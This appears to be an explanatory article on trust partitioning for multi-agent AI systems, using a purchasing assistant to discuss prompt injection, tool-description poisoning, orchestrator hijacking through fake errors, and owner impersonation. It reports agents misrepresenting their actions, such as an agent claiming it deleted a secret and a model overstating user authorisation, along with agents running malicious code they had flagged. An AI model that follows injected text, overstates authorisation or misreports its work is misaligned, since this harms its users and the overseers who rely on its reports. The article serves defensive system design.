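# Trust partitioning in AI systems that combine many sources, tools, agents and users

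## What it means to trust every input equally

Trust partitioning is the practice of sorting an AI system's inputs into classes and setting, for each class, which instructions the system will follow, what the input may change, and how much it counts as evidence. It is needed in systems that use large language models, which are programs that continue a text one small piece at a time. A model on its own only produces text. Developers make it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs when the model requests them, such as a web search or a bank transfer. Larger systems combine several agents. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) lists orchestrators, retrieval agents, reasoning agents and execution agents among the usual parts, with low-privilege agents fetching information and high-privilege agents taking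 consequential actions. An orchestrator divides work and assigns the parts to subagents, which carry them out.

Content reaches a component through channels, such as the system prompt, a user's message, a web page, a tool result, a memory entry or a message from another agent. The system prompt contains the standing instructions of the operator, who deploys the system. Some channels carry the words of a principal, a person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts and whose instructions it may have reason to follow, while others carry the words of strangers. When several components or users read and write the same memory, task list, file store or message board (shared state), the two are harder to tell apart because text that came in through one channel can come back through another.

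### A purchasing assistant

Suppose a company uses an assistant to buy its supplies. The IT department is the operator and writes the system prompt. The users are two employees, a buyer who chooses goods and places orders, and an accountant who approves payments. The assistant has a web reader, a subagent that opens suppliers' pages and returns summaries. The assistant also reads supplier email, negotiates with one supplier's agent, checks the internal ledger, keeps notes in a memory that both users share, and sends money through a payment tool.

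| Channel | What it carries | Whose words it may contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Spending limits, approved suppliers, standing rules | The operator |
| Buyer's messages | Requests to find, compare and order goods | The buyer, and the author of anything the buyer pastes in |
| Accountant's messages | Approvals, holds, questions about invoices | The accountant, and the author of anything the accountant pastes in |
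| Web reader | Summaries of product pages and price lists | Anyone who can publish or comment on the page |
| Supplier email | Quotes, invoices, delivery notices | Anyone who can write to the mailbox |
| Supplier's agent | Offers and counter-offers | The supplier, and anyone who can influence its agent |
| Internal ledger | Orders, balances, bank details on file | Accounting staff, and suppliers whose invoice text staff have copied into a description field |
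| Shared memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Both users, and indirectly every source the assistant has summarised |
| Payment tool | Confirmations and error messages | The payment provider, and the payee where its name or reference text appears |

Only the system prompt has a single author. The ledger looks like the company's own record and mostly is, but a supplier who knows that clerks copy invoice lines into it can add a sentence to it through an invoice.

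### One stream of tokens

The model receives a single row of numbers instead of such a table. Before each step, software joins the messages into one string and cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words that each have a number. OpenAI documents the procedure in its format guide for the gpt-oss models. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. A special token with the number 200006 opens the message. The role's name comes next, then a second special token that marks the start of the content, and a third closes the message. In the guide's example, a question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's reasoning, its call to a weather function and the function's reply all end up in the same row, from which the model computes what comes next. OpenAI ranks the roles, from system first to tool last, for instructions that conflict, but the model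 itself has to apply the ranking.

The label showing a message's source is therefore part of the text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) points out that the input contains no unforgeable record of origin, and that an attacker can write imitation role markers into a document. Careful software can stop outside text from producing the genuine special tokens, but this only partly helps because an imitation doesn't have to be exact. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured models' internal activations and found that a passage's style outweighs its role tag when the two conflict.

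A system that trusts every input equally is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in an input so that the model follows it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model was only meant to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview.

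Part of the cause lies at the first layer of the model. An ordinary model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and as Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, explain, it uses the same vector whether the token stands in an instruction or in data. "Pay" in the system prompt and "pay" in a supplier's email start out identical, and the model has to infer the difference from context. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put a limit on how well anyone could do this from the model's internal representations alone. If trusted and untrusted origins are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the origin is

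P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie, from 0 when they have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. The error reaches zero only when there is no overlap at all. At the first layer overlap is certain, since instructions and data use the same words. For the deeper layers, where context has done its work, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and do not prove it, so the result is weaker than the word "impossible" in their abstract suggests.

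Zverev and colleagues changed the model's first layer to mark which tokens are data. Software labels the data tokens, and the model rotates their vectors by a fixed quarter turn in each pair of coordinates, so the vectors encode the tokens' role from the start. They compared this design with ordinary models that had only delimiters and a prompt identifying the data. Averaged over six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the rotation lowered the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's intended effect) from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect injection and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

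### What makes a design flat

A system has a flat trust surface when inputs from all channels have the same power to instruct it, change its state or count as evidence. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. NHIMG's *Trust Surface*, an industry glossary entry, uses "trust surface" differently, to mean the whole area where an organisation must maintain confidence in its AI.

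A system whose model reads every input as a single stream of tokens is not necessarily flat, because the software around the model can still block a payment. A system can also be partly flat. For example, a developer might prevent web pages from triggering payments but let their text into shared memory unchecked, where it is trusted as much as the accountant's notes.

The alternative is a trust partition, which divides channels into classes and sets rules for what each class may command, write and support. In a system with several agents, the designer must also define the trust topology, a directed graph of which components may inform, instruct, delegate to or overrule which others. In the purchasing system, the supplier's agent could only inform the assistant, while the accountant could also instruct it about payments.

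### Command, belief and disclosure

Designs that trust every input equally treat authority, credibility and confidentiality as one question, although the three have different answers. Authority is a source's right to have its instructions followed for a given action and resource. Credibility is how much a source's report should change a belief. Confidentiality is about who may learn what.

Suppose a supplier emails that the printer paper will arrive two weeks late. The supplier is in the best position to know, so the assistant should change the expected date and tell the buyer. If the same email asks for payment in advance, the supplier's knowledge of its deliveries doesn't entitle it to that. The supplier has credibility without authority, and the reverse is just as common. Suppose an accountant puts a hold on an invoice, believing the goods never came, but the ledger shows that the warehouse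 signed for them last week. The assistant should point this out but keep the hold, because the accountant has the authority to stop a payment even when mistaken about the delivery.

Confidentiality can fail even when authority and credibility are both in order. In a case from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with a valid login asks a company agent for everyone's salary. The employee is a genuine user, and the answer from the personnel database would be accurate. But the agent is allowed to read the database and the employee is not, so the agent should have applied the employee's permissions rather than its own.

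Confidential information can leak without anyone asking for it. Bhattarai and Vu describe a research assistant that writes one scientist's methods into a shared playbook and later summarises them for a colleague, including unpublished research directions. Similarly, the purchasing assistant could quote one supplier's private offer to a rival's agent during a negotiation that the buyer had authorised.

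### Biba, Denning and the confused deputy

Three older ideas from computer security address parts of this problem and come up often in work on agents. The first is Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Until then, military computing had concentrated on who may read what. Biba gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Any number of routine programs may read it, but hardly anyone should be able to alter it, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. A single secrecy level cannot express both requirements, so Biba gave every program and every object a separate integrity level, based on how much damage sabotage would do.

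The strict form of the policy has two rules for data. A program may read an object only if the object's integrity level is at least as high as the program's own, and may modify an object only if the object's level is no higher than the program's. A program can therefore write only to objects whose level is no higher than that of any object it reads. When information passes through a chain of programs, the level can never rise from one object to the next, so low-integrity data cannot alter high-integrity data, however long the chain is.

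A second version, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers its level after each read to the minimum of its own level and the object's. After opening a supplier's email, the purchasing assistant would drop to the level of supplier email and could no longer write to the ledger. David C passes on nearly the same rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes a party's information should keep only that party's privileges. Biba already disliked how the policy behaved in practice, because a program's level can only go down. The program can lock itself out of objects it needs, and the only way to recover is to restart it.

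A looser version, the ring policy, allows reading at any level and controls only direct modification. Each program is responsible for checking what it has read. A developer who lets an assistant read everything and relies on the model to ignore bad instructions has in effect chosen this policy, with the model doing the checking.

Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* is about preventing secrets from leaking. Her model consists of storage objects, processes, a set of security classes, a relation and an operator. The relation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and the operator ⊕ gives the class of a combination. If a program computes a value from objects a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, the store is secure only if the classes of a₁, …, aₙ, combined with ⊕, may flow into the class of b. Under a few mild assumptions, the classes form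 a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a unique lowest class above them both, and ⊕ gives that class. In one of Denning's examples, each class is a set of properties, so a value derived from medical and financial records may go only into an object cleared for both.

The same construction works for origins. A sum the assistant computes from the ledger and an email has the class {ledger, email}, so a payment field that accepts only {ledger} rejects it. If the classes are simply ranked by trust, combining them gives the least-trust rule, which gives content derived from several sources no more authority than the least trusted of them.

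Denning also saw that information can travel without being copied. If b is not zero at the start, anyone who looks at b after the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow. Suppose the purchasing assistant takes both the amount and the account from the ledger, but pays as soon as an email reports that the goods have shipped. The email's author then decides when the money moves, even though nothing in the email is copied into the payment.

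The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy recalls a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters", because it had authority from both the user and its own permission, and had no way to specify which to use.

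Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the user's permissions and the compiler's own, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sets. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it. Hardy also notes that the code for debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, adding a payment tool to an assistant that had only summarised email changes the risk of reading email.

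*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a modern version of the incident. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without the limit that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end can verify who called it but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

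### What carries over to language models

Much of this carries over to AI systems if designers treat the model as the untrusted program and put the rules in the software around it, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues they should. The software can record the provenance of each piece of content, meaning where it came from and what transformed it. It can also keep an integrity label, a mark stored outside the text that shows how trustworthy a value's origins are. The software needs a way to raise these labels as well as lower them. An endorsement is a recorded, deliberate decision to raise a value's label for a stated purpose. For example, an accountant phones a supplier on a known number and confirms its new bank details, and the software then accepts that account number only for payments to that supplier.

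The fine-grained tracking carries over less well to language models. Denning's rules work on program statements, which show which variables went into a result. A model mixes everything in its context, and according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that its output carries the union of all the input labels. After a few steps, every value has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one value from another. Biba made the same complaint about the low-water mark, but the problem appears sooner with an agent because it reads so much.

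Hardy's remedy, capabilities, is also somewhat less effective for language models. A compiler's programmers decide where it uses each of its two capabilities, whereas a model chooses a tool after reading the email, which can influence the choice. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and advises developers to reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it can do. He says they cannot expect a cure like the one for SQL injection, where databases take commands and values separately. Capabilities still limit what a confused assistant can access, which may be most of what developers want from them in practice.

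Delegation between agents adds problems that did not arise with the compiler. *DelegateGuard* (2026) notes that an agent holding a permission may be able to declare its own labels, and that a subagent can wake and act after somebody has cancelled the task that created it. A designer also cannot forbid agents to follow all instructions they find in data, because some are useful, such as a supplier's documentation on how to use its ordering interface.

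The older models also barely address credibility. Biba defined integrity as adherence to a code of behaviour and stated that this implies nothing about the quality of the code. A signature on a supplier's invoice proves who sent it, but this doesn't prove the invoice is correct. False data can do harm even when it contains no instructions. An assistant that ignores every instruction in its email will still send money to the wrong place if it takes the account number from a forged invoice.

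## How systems fail when all inputs have the same authority

The case against a flat trust surface has four premises:

1. An agent reads several channels, and strangers can write to some of them.
2. The model sometimes follows an instruction that a stranger has placed in what it reads.
3. An instruction from any channel can trigger any action the system is able to take.
4. Attackers can choose which channel to write to.

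If all four hold, an attacker needs to succeed only in the weakest channel. The company with the purchasing assistant might guard its ledger well and train its accountant to spot fraud, but its payment tool would be no safer than the comment section on a supplier's product page. The designer decides whether text from a web page can trigger a payment, but has only some influence on how easily a model is fooled and can't stop strangers from writing web pages or attackers from choosing their targets.

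Suppose attackers compromise channel i with probability pᵢ over some period. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 20 channels at a rate of 1% each, P is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If one of the 20 is a public web page with a rate of 10%, P rises to about 26%. Lowering that page's rate to 1% would bring P back to about 18%. To get the same reduction from the other 19 channels, the company would have to halve the rate of every one.

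A flat design also makes the system less useful, because no single level of trust suits every source. If the assistant trusts all text as much as the accountant's messages, a web page can approve an invoice. If it trusts all text as little as a web page, the accountant can't approve one. A level in between would accept an approval from a persuasive web page and hold up a curt one from the accountant. Asking for confirmation before each payment works only if the confirmation has to come from the accountant and not from the next email in the inbox, and that requirement is already a small trust partition.

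### Whether channels fail independently

Independence is doubtful when one model reads all the channels, since text that misleads the model in an email will often mislead it on a web page too. Without that assumption, P can lie anywhere between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

For 20 channels at 1% each, the range is 1% to 20%, so 18% is close to the worst case. The argument depends only on the lower bound. However the channels are related, a flat system is never safer than its weakest channel.

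The best evidence that models share weaknesses comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action without mentioning it in its final answer. The researchers later ran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5.

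One group of nearly identical attack texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The scenarios placed the attacker's text in emails, code files, web interfaces and other content, so a single text can probably work in several channels of the same system.

When channels share weaknesses, it is less likely that at least one fails, but more likely that several fail together. The second effect matters when a designer adds a second model to check the first. If each model misses 1% of attacks independently, both miss 1 attack in 10,000. If 44% of the attacks that get past the first model also get past the second, both miss 44 in 10,000.

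Attackers can try again, so the 1% isn't a fixed property of a channel either. Participants succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts on Opus 4.5, but they eventually broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas. Unlike most real attackers, though, they could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

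### Web pages and retrieved documents

The simplest failure involves one agent and one document. Many agents answer questions by retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and copies matching passages into the model's context. An outsider who can add a document to the collection can therefore get text into that context.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents with access to a command line could be made to run a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The test covered 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instruction came directly in the user's message, 17 models (94.4%) ran the program. The researchers also hid the instruction in a document in tiny white type and had an innocent user ask a question that caused the agent to retrieve the document. In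 that case, 15 models (83.3%) ran the program.

These percentages are shares of models, so they are a poor measure of how often an attack works. The researchers tested each model against six versions of the attack, with up to three runs of each, and classed it as vulnerable if the attack succeeded even once. If the attack succeeded against a model in only 5% of runs, that model would still have a 60% chance of being classed as vulnerable after 18 runs. The researchers also kept the system prompts minimal to measure the models' own resistance rather than the effect of careful prompting.

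A record of the conversation would not have revealed these attacks, because every model that ran the program in the retrieval test also gave the user a correct answer. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls this a covert success, and its experiments on four models show that covert success depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after obeying the attacker. An attacker can encourage the agent to do so in the injected text.

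The failure appears in the log of tool calls as a retrieval followed by a command that the user's question didn't call for. To trace the cause, an auditor also needs the retrieved passages and their origins, stored next to the calls that followed. Dziemian and colleagues warn that such logs are too long for people to read in practice. A practical filter would pick out consequential actions that an agent took after reading text a stranger could have written.

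Attackers are already trying indirect prompt injection on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two investigations published in April 2026. Google searched an archive of two to three billion web pages a month and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Many of the other injections were harmless, such as pranks that ask an AI to change its tone. Forcepoint, a security company, found pages aimed at agents that can make payments, including one that spelled out a complete PayPal transaction. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Both searches counted injections on web pages, which may never have affected an agent.

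### Content that passes between agents

An orchestrator uses its subagents' reports to decide what to do next, so an outsider who can influence a report can influence the plan. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov call this control-flow hijacking in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). They tested it on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source multi-agent frameworks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though Crew AI worked only with the two GPT-4o models.

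The attack relies on a false error message. A user asks the system to open a file or web page, and the orchestrator sends a subagent to read it. The content includes a fake notice that the file will open only if it is run as a program. The subagent reports this as an ordinary error. The orchestrator, whose job includes working around errors, then tells another subagent to run the file. The attacker's text has now become an instruction from the orchestrator, which the other agents have good reason to follow.

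The attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time when it began on a web page, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. These are the researchers' averages across models. Simple means of the listed per-model rates would be higher in four of the five setups, at roughly 49% to 77%. Individual rates ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o mini in one AutoGen setup. Older injection templates, which tell the model to ignore its instructions, worked at most 1% of the time in the same systems. All four models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current systems, but a report can still influence the plan wherever an orchestrator adapts to errors.

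GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user openly asked for it, but it did so in 58% to 90% of the hijacking attempts. Its training against harmful requests helped little once the request looked like a step towards opening a file. In several Crew AI runs, the coding subagent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the system described a harmless file as asked, then looked through the rest of the folder, found an attack file that nobody had pointed it to, and executed it.

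The logs show a user's request to read something, then an error message, then the system executing something. The order to execute is attributed to the orchestrator, so a log of who instructed whom looks normal. An auditor needs the original text that the reading subagent received, because the subagent's summary may omit the odd wording that would reveal the attack.

### Requests from peer agents

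The third system that Lupinacci and colleagues built has two agents. The first answers users' questions from a document collection but has no command line. The second has one and carries out the first agent's requests. The researchers again hid the malicious instruction in a document, and the first agent passed the command to the second. All 18 models ran the program at least once, including the three that had resisted the retrieval attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4). Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safety standards to them than to people.

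The experiment doesn't establish that, because the sender, wording, job description and surrounding context all changed together, and any of them could explain the difference. In the retrieval test, the text around the command pressed the model to act at once and not ask for permission, which is the kind of language that reveals an attack. The second agent received only the bare command. Its system prompt described it as an agent that other agents invoke to complete specific operations, and it had no user's question to compare the command with, so it may have had no sign that the request was illegitimate. A fair test would have a human user send the same bare command to an agent with the same job description.

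A follow-up with three of the models also suggests that simple trust in peers doesn't explain the results. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool that only checks whether another computer responds. When the attack came from a user or a document, the models put the malicious command into the tool's input. When it came from a peer, they extracted the network address and ignored the rest, so the attack failed. The peer attack succeeded on all three models with a different restricted tool, which has a built-in option for running other programs. What the second agent's tool allowed it to do mattered at least as much as the source of the request. Even with the full command line, one of the six versions of the attack failed against about half the models.

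The second agent was able to run a stranger's program because nothing outside the model limited its permissions to what the user had asked for. Its log would show a routine request from the first agent. The poisoned document would appear only in the first agent's log, which might be on another machine. An auditor can connect the two logs only if every message carries an identifier for the user's original request.

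One agent's claim to another that the user has approved something is also weak evidence. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on those two models, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks by overstating what the user had authorised. An agent working with it would then receive a false approval, even without an attacker. A message containing malicious instructions can spread through a whole network of agents if it also includes an instruction for each recipient to pass it on.

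### People who are not the owner

Agents that accept messages from many people face a simpler attack, in which someone without authority just asks them to do something. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them and try to break them. Each agent had an owner, persistent memory, an email account, access to Discord and unrestricted command-line access on its own virtual machine. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

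The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. They listed and transferred files and ran commands for people with no connection to their owners. One researcher told an agent called Ash that a technical fault had lost some emails and that time was short, then asked for a list of recent messages. Ash handed over the details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated ones. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number that appeared in an email, but disclosed the number when the same person asked for the whole email.

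In one attack, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner and gave Ash orders. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was wrong and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the name. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory and instructions and reassigned administrative access. The check in the first channel gave no protection because the attacker could switch to a less secure channel with the same authority.

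In another attack, a researcher who was not Ash's owner gained lasting control over it. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document online, and later added a list of banned members and special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. The researcher had written to Ash's memory indirectly, by changing a page that the memory linked to.

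The agents also withstood many attacks. One refused to spread a malicious broadcast to other agents, whether the instructions came in encoded text, in an image or inside fake system tags. It refused more than 14 variations of the fake-tag attack. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails even though it had disclosed their contents. When a researcher made the same request to two agents, one complied, and the other refused and then persuaded it to be more careful. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures exist, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often they happen. The owners had placed almost no limits on the agents' tools, which made any lapse more serious.

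Logs of this kind of failure show an ordinary request and an ordinary action. They are useful only if they record both the requester's permanent account ID and the owner of the file or mailbox involved. A display name is not enough, because anyone can use it. With both records, an auditor could search for actions on one person's data that another person requested. The agent's own account of what it did is a poor substitute for these logs. In one case, an agent called Ash reported that it had deleted a secret, but Ash's owner found the email containing it still in the mailbox.

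### Tool descriptions

Like Ash's constitution, a tool description can be a text that an agent consults repeatedly and an outsider can change. Before a model handles a request, the software around it usually puts a list of the available tools into the context, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and its accepted inputs. The model reads this list to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. Whoever supplied a tool normally wrote its description.

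Suppose the purchasing company adds a currency converter from an outside supplier, and the converter's description includes a sentence about how to fill in payments. The buyer then asks the assistant to pay an invoice in the company's own currency, so the assistant never calls the converter. But the model has still read the converter's description, and if it gives every tool description the same authority, that sentence can change the account or reference it enters in the payment tool. This attack is called tool-description poisoning, and it happens when the model reads the tool descriptions, so restricting what the converter can do or running it on an isolated machine doesn't help.

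A poisoned tool description is present from the first step of every session, while an injected web page affects the agent only after the agent visits it. A developer who reviews the description when installing the tool may also miss changes the supplier makes later. The fix is to treat each description as information about its own tool, with no authority over other tools.

Skill files, which teach an agent how to do a task, carry a closely related risk. The software loads them into the context in much the same way. Shapira and colleagues cite Schmotz and colleagues (2025), who found that skill files allow very simple injections that can lead an agent to leak data.

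The logs contain a valid call to the payment tool with a wrong value, but no suspicious page or email before it. The wrong value, or the reason for it, appears only in the description of a tool that the agent never used, so an auditor who searches the tools' results for injected text will find nothing. The log therefore needs to include the full tool list as the model saw it, or at least a fingerprint that reveals any change since the last review.

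### Attack rates in 2026 and the hope for better models

Many developers hope that better models will recognise attacks, which would make the second premise false. Recent progress gives them some support. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an earlier competition on Gray Swan's platform in which participants broke every agent they tested and caused about one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition in which the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate of 3.2% was only slightly lower than in the earlier competition, and participants usually had to conceal the attack as well, so most of the visible progress was in the best models.

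The best models improved further during 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark that allows an attacker up to 15 attempts. Attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. This is the cleanest evidence of progress, since the developer and the test stayed the same. Anthropic, which makes both models, also says that Opus 5's largest gain in agent safety was in resistance to prompt injection. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 3% of the time, so the attempts were not fully independent. Allowing up to 15 attempts still made the attacker about ten times as likely to succeed.

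In December 2026 Gray Swan published a tracker comparing current models, again with up to 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at 2.3%, and Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Open-weight models did much worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

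| Test | Low rates | High rates | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public competition, share of all attempts | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gray Swan benchmark, mid-2026, up to 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; Claude Mythos 5: 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% | The Space Lab |
| Gray Swan tracker, December 2026, up to 15 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% | Fakti.bg |

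Attack success rates from different tests can't be ranked together because the attacks and scenarios differ. Even within one test, the attacks may suit some models better than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns of this when it presents results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against Claude models. Developers also differ in what they publish. A mid-2026 comparison in VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* lists injection results in four settings for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and none for Google's Gemini 3 models.

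More capable models aren't reliably more resistant to prompt injection. Across the 13 models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success (r = −0.31), which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Training against injection seems to matter more. Anthropic's browser tests show the same pattern, with attacks succeeding 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards but 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

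With safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, compared with a success rate of 3.7% without them. The Decoder reports that one safeguard scans incoming content for hidden instructions and the other blocks dangerous actions. The improvement therefore came from software around the model. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if real attacks resemble the test scenarios.

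A model that got much better at spotting attacks would still face attacks that look like normal requests. "Pay this invoice by Friday" is a legitimate instruction from the accountant, but the same words are an attack when they come from a supplier's web page. The model can tell the two apart only if it reliably knows where the words came from and which sources may order payments. Mythos 5.1, for example, resisted indirect injection better than its predecessor, but one of its weaknesses was accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. A system with a better model therefore still needs a trust partition, which either the model or the surrounding software could enforce.

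ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* reports that when OpenAI updated its AI browser in December 2025, it compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Even low success rates add up. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside items a day, one in a hundred contains an attack, and each attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, as in the single-attempt test of Opus 5. Attackers would succeed about seven times a year, and in a system that gives all inputs the same authority, any of those attacks could reach the payment tool.

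## Deciding who may give instructions

Before a designer can stop a supplier's web page from ordering a payment, someone has to decide who may order one. The decision takes five steps:

1. List every channel through which text reaches a model, including tool descriptions, skill files, memory entries and messages between agents.
2. For each channel, write down everyone who can put text into it, directly or through another source.
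3. Name the principal whose words the channel carries, if there is one.
4. For each action the system can take, decide which principals may order it, which must also approve it and which may stop it.
5. Decide what happens when principals disagree, or when nobody has authority over an action.

Mistakes are easiest to make in step 2, because people tend to write down who is supposed to use a channel rather than who can. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, only Ash was supposed to write to its memory, but a researcher steered Ash through a linked document. It helps to start with each outside supplier and ask where text written by that supplier could turn up a week later.

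In step 3, many channels have no principal. The supplier's agent acts for the supplier, but the purchasing assistant doesn't. When the buyer pastes a stranger's email into a message, the software can keep the buyer's words separate from the stranger's if the interface has a field for pasted text. Otherwise the least-trust rule applies, and the assistant can't follow instructions in the mixed text to do anything consequential.

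### Authority over actions

In step 4, each person starts with no authority and gets only what their job requires. If people already have accounts in other company systems, it is sensible to limit an agent acting for them to their existing permissions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance to this effect from specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

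Authority over an action doesn't always cover every detail of it. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells a returns agent to refund $10,000. The customer may request a refund on that order, but the amount has to come from the order record. Similarly, an accountant approves a payment, but the account number comes from the bank details on file.

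A spending limit alone doesn't specify what an agent may buy. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. For example, an assistant with permission to spend $500 on paper would exceed its authority if it bought a $500 chair instead.

For the purchasing assistant, the result might look like this:

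| Action | Who may order it | Who must also approve it | Who may stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare products and request quotes | Buyer | Nobody | Buyer |
| Order from an approved supplier, within the spending limit | Buyer | Nobody | Buyer |
| Order on terms that require payment in advance | Buyer | Accountant | Buyer or accountant |
| Pay an invoice that matches an order | Accountant | Nobody | Accountant |
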